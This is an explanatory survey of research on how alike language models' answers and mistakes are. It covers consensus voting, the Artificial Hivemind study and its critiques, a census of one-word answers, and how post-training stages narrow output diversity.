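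Even when the co-failure rate is low, a user may not be able to get close to the limit. Chen trained a router on easier questions, where the best of 15 models scored about 90 percent. The router captured only 9 percent of the possible improvement over that model, a gain indistinguishable from zero. When GPT-5-mini chose the model, it picked that same one every time. Another model was often right when the best one was wrong, but the question alone gave little indication of which.

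### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement is most informative when wrong answers can differ. Liu gave this idea a simple form. Suppose a question has one especially tempting wrong answer, and each model that errs chooses it with probability s. For M models,

P(all give the tempting wrong answer) = β · s^M.

If four models all fail on the same 10 percent of questions and s is 0.5, they unanimously give the tempting answer on only 0.6 percent of questions. Models can therefore fail on the same questions and still rarely agree on a wrong answer. Kohli's judges had only three labels to choose from, so their wrong votes could vary less than wrong answers to a mathematics problem, which can have any number of them.

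Liu used agreement among the four models from the earlier GPQA test, including Qwen3-235B, to select from Qwen's 12 candidate answers to a problem. Each model answered the problem once without seeing the candidates, and Liu selected the answer that most of them supported. Liu compared this method with four verifiers, which are models trained to score solutions.

Consensus selected the right answer on 96.6 percent of MATH-500 problems, and the four trained verifiers did so on 92.8 to 95.6 percent. Consensus clearly beat three of the verifiers, but its lead over the best one was not statistically significant. On GPQA, consensus scored 35.9 percent and the verifiers 26.8 to 32.3 percent, and the lead over the best verifier was again not significant. These scores are far below the 85 percent that the best model reached on Chen's multiple-choice version. The GPQA comparison deserves less weight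 because Liu's grading program had rejected at least two correct answers among the unanimous "errors".

Voting among different models was also more accurate than voting among repeated answers from one model. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a majority vote among 32 answers from one model was right 43 percent of the time, while a vote among four different models was right 70 percent of the time. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Most of the drop in correlation therefore came from using a different model, even one from the same family.

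Unanimous answers were reliable in mathematics. All four models agreed on 85 percent of MATH-500 problems, and 99.5 percent of those answers were right. On GPQA, unanimous answers matched the key only 77 percent of the time. Liu also acknowledges that voting does not beat the strongest model when the others are much weaker.

Chen's results suggest the same condition. In 455 groups of three models with unequal abilities, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard test, and 2 points less accurate on an easier one. To separate diversity from ability, Chen then compared votes among different models of similar accuracy with votes among repeated answers from the best of those models. With three answers per vote, the different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate on the hard test. On MATH-500 the gain was 2.0 points and not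 statistically significant.

Differences between models may also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The strong model improved more on tasks where the two had been less alike before training. The weaker models may have supplied information that the stronger ones lacked, but the correlation alone doesn't establish this.

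### Applicants whom every firm rejects

For a job applicant, the equivalent of co-failure is rejection by every employer. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market using the models' ratings of real résumés, with up to 20 firms recruiting for the same job. Each firm picked one of the language models at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. With 20 firms, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews.

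If the firms had chosen their interviewees at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. If they had all used the same model, it would have been 75 percent. Using a mixture of models therefore gave many more people a chance than using one model, but far fewer than random selection would have.

Not all of these rejections were mistakes. Even if all twenty firms had judged every applicant perfectly, they would have rejected the same 75 percent, because the simulation gave them all the same job description. Real firms have different vacancies, which should spread their interviews across more applicants. The simulation measures how strongly the models' rankings overlap, but not how many of the rejected applicants deserved an interview.

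## Likeness of answers to open-ended questions

The error agreement rate and CAPA both require an answer key, so neither can measure how similar models' stories or slogans are. Counting identical answers does not work for longer texts either, because two stories can have the same plot without sharing a sentence.

Researchers usually compare long answers by embedding similarity, the cosine similarity between the vectors that an embedding model produces for them. The average over pairs of answers to the same prompt is called within-model similarity when both answers come from one model, and between-model similarity when they come from different models. Neither average means much alone, because any two sensible answers to the same prompt share a topic and some vocabulary. Showing that models are unusually alike requires a baseline, ideally human answers to the same prompts.

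### The Artificial Hivemind study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued that models repeat themselves and resemble one another. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4 models, and put 100 of these to more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. Each model answered every prompt 50 times. The models sampled from their own probabilities, excluding only the least likely tokens, which together made up the last 10 percent of the probability. These settings left plenty of room for variety. The researchers then converted the answers into vectors with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

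The average similarity among a model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 for 79 percent of model-prompt combinations. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

For each prompt, the team also took the 50 most similar answers out of the 1,250 from the 25 models. On average, these 50 came from about eight models. They would all have come from a single model if every model had its own distinctive answers.

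The paper's best-known example is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". In a two-dimensional plot of the vectors, the answers seemed to form two groups, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

### A stricter baseline

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They gave the metaphor prompt to 15 mostly newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and also obtained from Jiang and colleagues the original answers of 43 models. They then used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to read almost all of the answers and record what each compared time to.

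| Time compared to | 15 models, 750 answers | 43 original models, 2,150 answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| The next most common image | 18.4% (a sculptor) | 4.5% (a thief) |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares can add up to more than 100 percent. In both sets, one metaphor dominates and many rarer ones make up the rest, so the description of two clusters is wrong. Correcting it does not make the models look more varied, because 85.1 percent of the 617 answers in the newer set that used only one metaphor used the river.

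The picture was misleading because it left out most of the differences between answers. Its two dimensions captured only 18 percent of the variation among the 43 models' vectors. Time was also a favourable choice of topic. Schaeffer and colleagues tried 12 topics, including love, food and the internet, and time produced the least variety within models.

Their main objection is that the baseline is too low. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, which is about 0.11. Answers from any writers who stay on topic will be more similar than that. For example, metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief express different ideas but share a subject, length and style.

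Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. They identified these pairs by clustering the vectors and, separately, by having Claude label the idea in each answer.

| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different clusters (50 prompts) | 0.72 | 32% |
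| Same prompt, different labelled ideas (15 prompts) | 0.70 | 20% |

A similarity of 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers express the same idea. An average of 0.8 is also ambiguous, because it could come from 50 loose variations on one idea or from a set in which most answers are nearly identical and a few are quite different.

Part of the effect remains with the stricter baseline. In the original study, 61 percent of pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. But those 61 percent were pairs of answers by the same model, so the figure is better evidence of repetition within models than of likeness between them. A baseline made only of different ideas is also easy to exceed, because people sometimes have the same idea too.

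The figure of eight models per 50 answers has a similar problem. If the answers were indistinguishable by model, the 50 would come from about 22 models on average. Eight lies between the two extremes, and nobody has measured the equivalent figure for 25 diverse writers.

Schaeffer and colleagues confirm the basic measurement, finding an average within-model similarity of 0.805 in the newer models they tested. They dispute what it means, and they explicitly leave open whether the Artificial Hivemind is real. Settling that requires human answers to the same prompts. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so models that favour the image may be reproducing a human preference. They ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but did not use the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

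Asking a model to write as a poet known for startling imagery made its answers more varied by every embedding measure. Among the answers Claude could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent under the strongest rewordings of the instructions. The effective number of ideas rose slightly, from 3.3 to 4.0, but this could be due to chance.

### Comparisons with human writers

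A month later, a study in 13 languages, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026), supplied some of the missing human answers. It used 390 prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Most of the prompts had at least three human responses. The researchers had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt 50 times and used the same embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

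| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

The fairest comparison is between how alike different models' answers are and how alike different people's answers are. Models were more alike in 12 of the 13 languages, and 245 of the 253 pairs of models scored above the human average. All eight exceptions involved one of two very small models whose writing breaks down outside English. Incoherent text lowers similarity scores, so it can be mistaken for diversity. People were more alike than models only in Basque, and the gap between models and people was generally smaller in languages the models handled badly.

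The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human answers 585, and a longer answer has more room for the standard points on a topic. Cutting every answer to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between one model's repeated answers and different people's answers. Davey and colleagues did not report this check for answers from different models, so length could account for some of the difference between 0.750 and 0.657.

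Fiction shows a similar pattern. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories by ten models and by people, using an automated method to judge which of two stories was closer to a third. Depending on the model, the method judged only 9 to 17 percent of its stories closer to a human-written story than to another model's.

Models differ more in some settings. *Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) reports similarity scores of 0.75 to 0.78 between conversational replies from the same model, but only 0.44 to 0.60 between replies from different models. Scores from different embedding models are not comparable, but the gap within this study is large enough that a user who switched models would have received noticeably different replies.

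### A census of one-word answers

One-word answers can be compared without embeddings, because two answers either match or do not. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 96 prompts to 105 models from more than 20 developers, usually asking each model the same prompt eight times. Nearly all the prompts name a category with many valid members, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." One asks the model to pick any word. After merging plurals and spelling variants, Parikh had 78,348 valid answers.

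Oak made up 95 percent of the models' answers for trees, hammer 95 percent for tools and carrot 92 percent for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of the total, and in the median category the most common answer made up 58 percent. The least concentrated category was virtues, where honesty led with 23 percent. When the models could pick any word in English, 46 percent of their answers were "serendipity".

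The 87 models from major developers gave slightly more concentrated answers than the whole group, with "serendipity" at 49 percent, so small or unusual models did not cause the concentration. Most of the favourites remained when Parikh removed the one-word limit, and oak still led with 95 percent. Names of people were an exception. Picasso was the leading painter in one-word answers, but Vincent van Gogh led when models could write more.

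To score each model, Parikh uses answer-choice surprisal, which measures how unexpected a model's answers are given everyone else's. For an answer that the other models gave n times,

surprisal = −log₂ [ (n + 1) / (T + V) ],

where T is the total number of answers from the other models and V is the number of different answers, including those of the model in question. Adding 1 to n keeps the surprisal finite for an answer that no other model gave. A model's score is the average over all its answers, and each additional bit means that its answers are half as likely among the other models.

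For example, suppose the other models named 124 trees: 111 oaks, 7 maples and 6 willows. A new model answers "oak" six times, "maple" once and "baobab" once. Together, they gave four different answers, so T + V = 124 + 4 = 128.

| Answer | Times given by other models | Estimated probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 111 | 112/128 | 0.19 bits |
| Maple | 7 | 8/128 | 4 bits |
| Baobab | 0 | 1/128 | 7 bits |

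The model's score for trees is (6 × 0.19 + 4 + 7)/8, or about 1.5 bits. A model that always answered "oak" would score about 0.2.

Across all categories, scores ran from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. American frontier models averaged 1.54, and the six models Parikh classes as persona- or community-tuned averaged 2.50. A high score can come from a stable preference, such as Claude Fable 5's choice of gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, or from randomness. WizardLM-2, from the persona and community group, scored 3.04 with normal sampling but 0.94 when Parikh asked for its most likely answer each time, so those answers were the usual ones.

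Reasoning before answering also made models more conventional. The 25 models that let users turn reasoning off scored an average of 2.10 without reasoning and 1.54 with each service's default settings.

### Runners-up and word frequency

Models that avoid the most common answer usually agree on the next one. Mustard accounted for 91 percent of the condiments other than ketchup, and Tesla for 95 percent of the inventors other than Edison. Answers were also similar when Parikh asked an earlier group of 44 models for an unusual fruit, with 44 percent of them durian and 34 percent rambutan. The request did widen the range somewhat, from four different fruits with the ordinary prompt to 12.

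Parikh used a database of word frequencies to test whether models give whichever word is most common in ordinary text, and found that frequency explained little. The leading answer was the most frequent word among the answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more common than "carrot" but made up 4 of 828 vegetable answers, and "serendipity" ranked 113th by frequency among the 122 words that models picked. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the leading answer's share would have averaged 12 percent instead of 63 percent. More frequent words did receive somewhat more answers within a category, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, so frequency affects which answers models give but rarely determines the leading one.

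Models from the same family also gave the same rare answers more often than expected from their general tendency to avoid popular answers. No single pair of models stood out, but 96 one-word answers contain too few rare choices for a sensitive test of pairs.

### How people answer the same questions

Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers that American undergraduates gave when asked to list members of categories in a 2004 study by Van Overschelde, Rawson and Dunlosky. Twenty categories appear in both Parikh's set and theirs.

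| | Models | People's first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, average of 20 categories | 69% | 36% |
| Oak, for a tree | 95% | 31% |
| Orange, for a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato, for a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |
| United States, for a country | 0.2% | 66% |

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception, occupations, was close to a tie. The other was countries, where most students named their own while the models spread their answers over Japan, France, Canada and others.

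The comparison is not a matched experiment, because the students listed as many examples as they could, while each model gave one answer and then started afresh. Wording can also change the results a great deal. Diamond made up 30 percent of answers when the prompt asked for a gemstone and 88 percent when it asked for "a precious stone", the phrase the students saw. Parikh used the students' exact wording for the six categories where the prompts differed, but only on the earlier group of 44 models. The 20 shared categories also tend to have an obvious typical member, so 69 percent overstates the concentration across the whole census.

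Counting eight answers from each model confuses a model's tendency to repeat itself with its similarity to other models. Parikh therefore gave every model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. This widened the gap between models and people, with the most common answer receiving 75 percent of the models' votes compared with 34 percent of people's. One vote per model may still be too many, because related models are unlikely to choose independently and the panel has 16 versions of GPT alone.

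The students were similar in age and nationality, which probably made their answers more alike than those of a broader group, so the contrast with the models is more striking. The models' answers also make the human preference for rivers a less likely explanation of the metaphor results, at least as far as single words can show. The models gave popular human answers even more often than the students did, and sometimes favoured different ones. The two groups shared a leading answer in only five of the 14 categories.

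### Similar things in different words

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared whole answers with 25 measures in five groups: meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. A one-word answer has no style or structure to compare, and a single embedding score captures little of either. Some of the 25 measures count shared sequences of words, and others check whether answers use lists and headers or open with the same kind of phrase.

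They first checked what embeddings measure. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form, with three ratings for each pair. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and at only 0.14 with the ratings of form, which was too weak to distinguish from zero. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation with meaning to 0.61. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave it three out of five for meaning and one for form.

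Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 prompts, with 30 answers from each model to each prompt. To put all the measures on one scale, they calculated

normalised similarity = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within).

D_within is the average distance between two answers by the same model to one prompt, and D_between is the same average for answers by different models. D_random is the distance between answers drawn at random from all prompts and models. The score is 1 if answers from different models are as close to each other as answers from the same model, and 0 if they are no closer than random answers.

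| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pair | Normalised similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence meaning | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Longest shared word sequence (ROUGE-L) | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 | 0.505 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.433 |
| Shared short phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
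| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.242 |
| Opening phrases | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |
| Closing phrases | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words". The models also had similar grammar and emotional tone, but each had its own way of laying out, beginning and ending an answer.

The normalised scores exaggerate this contrast. The random pairs used for the meaning score mostly answer different prompts, an easy baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. If the random distance for embeddings were 0.30, about what they found for different ideas on the same prompt, the score would be 0.62 instead of 0.905. This is only a rough illustration, because the two teams used different embedding models.

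The opposite problem affects openings and closings. A model may begin its answers in the same way whatever the question. Because 17 out of 18 random pairs come from different models, the random distance is then almost the same as the distance between models, which pushes the score towards zero even if the models differ only slightly. Qiu and colleagues recommend reading the scores as a relative ranking, alongside the raw distances.

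The raw distances still support the general conclusion. Differences in opening phrases were almost five times as large between models as within them. BLEU, converted from distance to overlap, was 0.16 for two answers from the same model, 0.06 for two from different models and 0.01 for random pairs. Answers from different models therefore share much less wording than repeated answers from one model, but clearly more than unrelated texts.

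The choice of models limits how far this finding applies to frontier models. Fifteen of the 18 came from five open-weight families, with one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. The other three were small or fast versions of DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT. Qiu and colleagues also used the 15 to measure change over time and found different trends for meaning and wording.

### Agreement with readers

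The human comparisons so far involved people who wrote or listed answers on request. Giving everyone the same instruction can itself make their answers more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) instead uses data from a platform where people highlight passages of web pages for their own purposes, without instructions and usually without seeing other people's highlights. The study covers 120 documents and 2,523 sets of highlights.

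The researchers asked 18 models from 11 developers to rank every sentence in each document by importance and kept the top fifth. For readers who had highlighted more than that, they drew the same number of sentences at random from the highlights, and they left out readers who had highlighted fewer. Two readers may choose the same sentences just because both favour the beginning of a page, so the measure subtracts the overlap expected from position and length:

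excess agreement = (sentences shared − sentences expected to be shared) / sentences chosen.

The expected number comes from repeatedly replacing each chosen sentence with one of similar length from a similar place in the document. A typical document has 70 sentences, and each reader or model chooses 14 of them.

| | Shared | Expected from position and length | Excess agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
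| Two readers | 4.1 of 14 | 3.5 | 0.040 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 8.7 of 14 | 5.9 | 0.203 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 are an extreme case. The median excess agreement across all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, a little over twice the figure for readers, and the smallest models agreed with one another no more than readers did. Older algorithms for picking out key sentences had a median excess agreement of about zero, so using a computer program did not automatically produce agreement.

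Models were no closer to readers than readers were to each other. Their excess agreement with readers ranged from 0.006 to 0.047, and even the highest value was not clearly above the 0.040 among readers. Once the researchers controlled for position and length, the sentences that only models chose did not differ reliably from those that only readers chose in vocabulary, punctuation or any other surface feature they tested.

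The size of the gap between models and readers depends partly on how the study selected sentences from each group. It took each model's highest-ranked sentences, but readers' highlights have no ranking, so it drew from them at random and may have discarded the ones that mattered most. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe applied the same random draw to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, the models' excess agreement fell from 0.203 to 0.122. This halved the gap, though the models' figure was still three times the readers'.

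The models also shared a task, while the readers each had their own purposes. To estimate how much this matters, the researchers gave one model two different goals: ranking sentences by importance and predicting what readers would highlight. The two sets of choices agreed 39 percent as much as repeated answers to the same instruction did. By a comparable calculation, two readers agreed about 16 percent as much as two random draws from one reader's highlights did. A shared goal therefore probably explains a good part of the models' agreement, but a model with two different goals still agreed with itself more than two people agreed with each other.

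## The stage of training at which answers converge

A finished model doesn't show when in training its answers came to resemble other models' answers. A few open projects publish a checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, after each training stage, so researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts. Most studies use Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI. Tülu 3 applies the institute's post-training to Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Both projects use supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning.

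### Similarity after each stage

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) gave four such models the 100 prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*, using the same sampling settings and embedding model as the original study. The table shows the average similarity between 50 answers that one checkpoint gave to the same prompt.

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
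|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is already strong after supervised fine-tuning and that later stages add only modestly to it. This describes Olmo better than Tülu. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differ. By that standard, Tülu's answers were hardly repetitive after fine-tuning, and most of their convergence came from DPO.

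These figures compare each model only with itself. Qiu and colleagues also compared Olmo 3 7B with Tülu 3 8B. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after fine-tuning. It fell by about a third, to 0.172, after DPO, and then to 0.164 after reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning also made the two models differ in style, such as in whether they used headers or stock opening and closing phrases. These differences had grown by the end of post-training, although the content of the models' answers had become more alike.

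### What base models already favour

Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so Fortier and colleagues left them out of the stage comparison and tested them separately. They had three base models from different developers complete metaphors on five topics. The answers varied widely after a plain opening such as "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". One image was usually clearly more common than the others when they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the opening, as a chatbot might.

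| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river (87%) | thief (85%) | thief (76%) |
| Doubt | shadow (51%) | shadow (30%) | shadow (37%) |
| Language | bridge (21%) | bridge (56%) | bridge (43%) |
| Nostalgia | time machine (30%) | blanket (31%) | ghost (16%) |
| Hope | light (33%) | candle (29%) | lighthouse (34%) |

Separately pretrained models therefore share some top answers before any post-training, though all three models agreed on only two of the five topics.

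The favourites also depend on the prompt. When three well-known metaphors preceded the request, 82 percent of the metaphors for time compared it to a river. With three less conventional examples, only 27 percent did, and most of the rest were spread over 26 other images. A chatbot-like opening may lead a base model to imitate chatbot text from the web, so a favourite in a recent base model may come from earlier assistants rather than human writers.

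To find out what fine-tuning adds, the team trained the Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other topics. This taught it the format without suggesting an answer. Across the five topics, the most common image made up an average of 39 percent of its metaphors. Only two of the five leading images, the river for time and the shadow for doubt, matched those in the table, so the base model must have had several candidate images for the other topics.

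The team then added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When this was already the most common metaphor for the topic, its average share rose to 69 percent. When it was a food metaphor, such as "Time is a sandwich", the model never adopted it, although it was trained on the example about 14 times. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. However, the model did adopt the food metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of the example, which suggests that fine-tuning can introduce a new metaphor with enough repetition. Commercial fine-tuning sets are also far larger, and one model's habitual phrases could recur in them thousands of times.

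In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) found a similar pattern when models made random choices, such as rolling a die or picking a number. They worded each of 15 tasks in 100 ways and sampled 2,000 answers for each wording from the checkpoints of Tülu 3 and the older Olmo 2.

The numbers the base models chose most often changed with the wording of the prompt. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers followed nearly the same distribution whatever the wording, and this distribution resembled one that the base model had produced for a particular wording. Later training stages mostly concentrated probability on the options this distribution already favoured. Samanta and colleagues could also match one family's fine-tuned answers with a distribution from the other family's base model. But they picked the closest of 100 distributions for each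 match, so some resemblance would have appeared anyway.

### One-word answers at each stage

Parikh gave each checkpoint the census's 96 one-word prompts 20 times. The table shows average surprisal and the share of answers that match the most common one. Surprisal is lower when a checkpoint's answers are more common among the 105 models in the census.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
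|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.88 bits, 23% | 2.44 bits, 54% | 2.18 bits, 58% | 2.15 bits, 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.82 bits, 25% | 3.74 bits, 37% | 3.36 bits, 43% | 3.26 bits, 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 bits, 5% | 5.62 bits, 22% | 5.75 bits, 19% | 5.92 bits, 18% |

Supervised fine-tuning brought the largest change in all three. Olmo's answers became slightly more conventional afterwards, while Tülu's became slightly less so.

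The first step looks larger than it is, because a base model continues text and may not answer the question. It might follow "Name a tree" with another instruction, and the scoring would treat a stray word from that instruction as its answer. A word that none of the 105 models gave scores nearly 10 bits. If a little under half of the 32B base model's outputs were stray words and the rest were as conventional as the fine-tuned model's, the average would already be 5.88 bits.

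Parikh also read the models' probabilities directly, which doesn't require the model to produce an answer. For each category, he took the six or so most common answers in the census and checked which one the model rated most likely. The base models rated the most common census answer highest in 56 to 68 percent of categories, compared with 17 percent by chance. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68 percent both before and after fine-tuning, but that answer's share of the probability among these candidates rose from 44 to 58 percent.

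Fine-tuning thus taught the model to answer and made it more consistent in choosing answers it already favoured. The test covers only answers that were popular in the census, so it would miss a base model's preference for any other answer. Chance is also a lenient baseline, because more frequent words have some advantage.

"Serendipity", the most common answer in the census when models could pick any word, fits this account less well. The 32B base model never gave it in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning it was the top answer, at 14 percent, but it fell to 7 percent after DPO and 2 percent after reinforcement learning. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of them, a simulated tool returns random words, most often "serendipity". Parikh treats this as a correlation, since nobody has retrained the model without those examples.

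### Why preference optimization can narrow answers

Preference optimization can turn a slight preference into a strong one. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, review the theory. If the developer rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, the best possible model gives answer y to prompt x with probability

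π(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ),

where π_start is the model before this stage, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model says "oak" 60 percent of the time and "maple" 40 percent. If raters like "oak" only slightly more, by 0.2 points of reward, and β is 0.1, the odds of "oak" rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its share becomes 92 percent.

Raters seem to have such a bias. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that people favour answers that are already likely under a base model, even among equally correct ones. If the same answer is the most likely one under different developers' base models, preference optimization would make it more likely still in all of them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward tends to concentrate a model on a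 few outcomes even when the reward is unbiased.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Mingyi Liu (2026) attributes the loss of variety in answers to factual questions to DPO. Liu measured the share of questions on which ten answers from one model all fell into a single cluster of similar wording. For Zephyr, which is built on Mistral 7B, this share rose from 0 percent in the base model to 1.5 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0 percent after DPO. DPO added more than fine-tuning did, but both effects are small, and Tülu 3 reached only 0.5 percent after all its post-training. Qwen3-14B changed far more, from 1.0 to 28.5 percent, but without intermediate checkpoints the comparison can't show which stage was responsible.

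### The role of the training data

Supervised fine-tuning does not have to make answers less varied. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small assistants on people's responses to three large social surveys. Beforehand, two answers to the same question coincided 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did for three of the four models. With enough human data, all four came close to the human rate. The team also proved that the gap between the model's and the data's rates of coinciding answers cannot exceed

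√KL(data ‖ model),

the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model. A model that closely imitates its training data must therefore be about as varied as the data. By the same reasoning, a model that closely imitates a repetitive teacher will be repetitive too.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the Think, Instruct and RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 7B. On 15 tasks, they measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt varied in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

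| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think's first training stage used outputs from only two models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and trained on answers from more sources, including several GPT models. This restored a median of 40 percent of the lost diversity, leaving more for DPO to remove. Differences in training data may therefore explain why studies trace convergence to different stages, although the two versions also had different starting points.

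Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers, which were not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38 percent of the drop in diversity remained on one programming test and 83 percent remained on a test of following instructions.

Two DeepSeek models in Parikh's census show how much training after the original pretraining can matter. V3-0324 and V3.2 both descend from the pretraining run behind DeepSeek-V3, though V3.2 also had further training on that base. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits, close to most leading models, while V3.2 scored 3.23, the third highest of the 105 models. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only seven categories. Their most common answers differed in 40 categories.

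Much of this gap came from how widely V3.2's answers varied. When Parikh asked for each model's most likely answer, the scores were 1.48 and 2.03. Later training had changed some of V3.2's most likely answers, but had mostly made V3.2 give them less consistently.

The evidence suggests that pretraining supplies many of the favourite answers that models share, and that later training determines how consistently a model gives them. Supervised fine-tuning has the larger effect on one-word answers, while DPO makes whole answers from different models more similar. Claims about these two stages conflict partly because researchers measured different things. None of the studies retrained a model on the same pretraining data with only one later stage changed, so each stage's exact contribution is still unknown.

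### How far this applies to closed models

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish checkpoints from each training stage of their leading models, so Parikh extends his results to them only by analogy. The analogy is most convincing for pretraining, because closed models probably learn from much of the same web text and three separately trained base models already shared some favourite answers.

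The evidence is weaker for supervised fine-tuning. Olmo's fine-tuning data contain answers written by GPT models, and the census used to measure how conventional Olmo's answers are also includes GPT models. Some of Olmo's large shift towards the common answers could therefore be distillation from GPT models. Distillation would explain how an open model came to share the other models' favourite answers, but not how the first assistants came to favour them.

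The open pipelines are also few and closely related, since the Allen Institute built Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. Their checkpoints have at most 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. The finished models do not always give the same answers as commercial assistants. Olmo 3.1 32B, for example, rarely chose "serendipity".

The scores of open and closed models are hard to compare directly. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning scored 3.57 bits when Parikh ran a compressed copy himself and 1.90 through a commercial service. Changes between checkpoints are more reliable than final scores, but they don't measure how much a closed developer's longer or different post-training adds.

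## Whether leading models grew more alike from 2020 to 2026

Most measurements so far show how alike a group of models was when researchers tested it, but not whether earlier models were less alike. A few studies have compared models' open-ended answers by release date, going back to 2023. No study seems to have compared mistakes this way, and there is very little evidence of any kind about how alike models were before 2023.

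### What a proper comparison would need

For a proper comparison, researchers would ask models from every year the same questions and compare each model only with others released at about the same time. They would use models from the same developers throughout, because adding a new company could by itself change the average. They would also ask each model every question several times, to distinguish differences between models from variation in a single model's answers.

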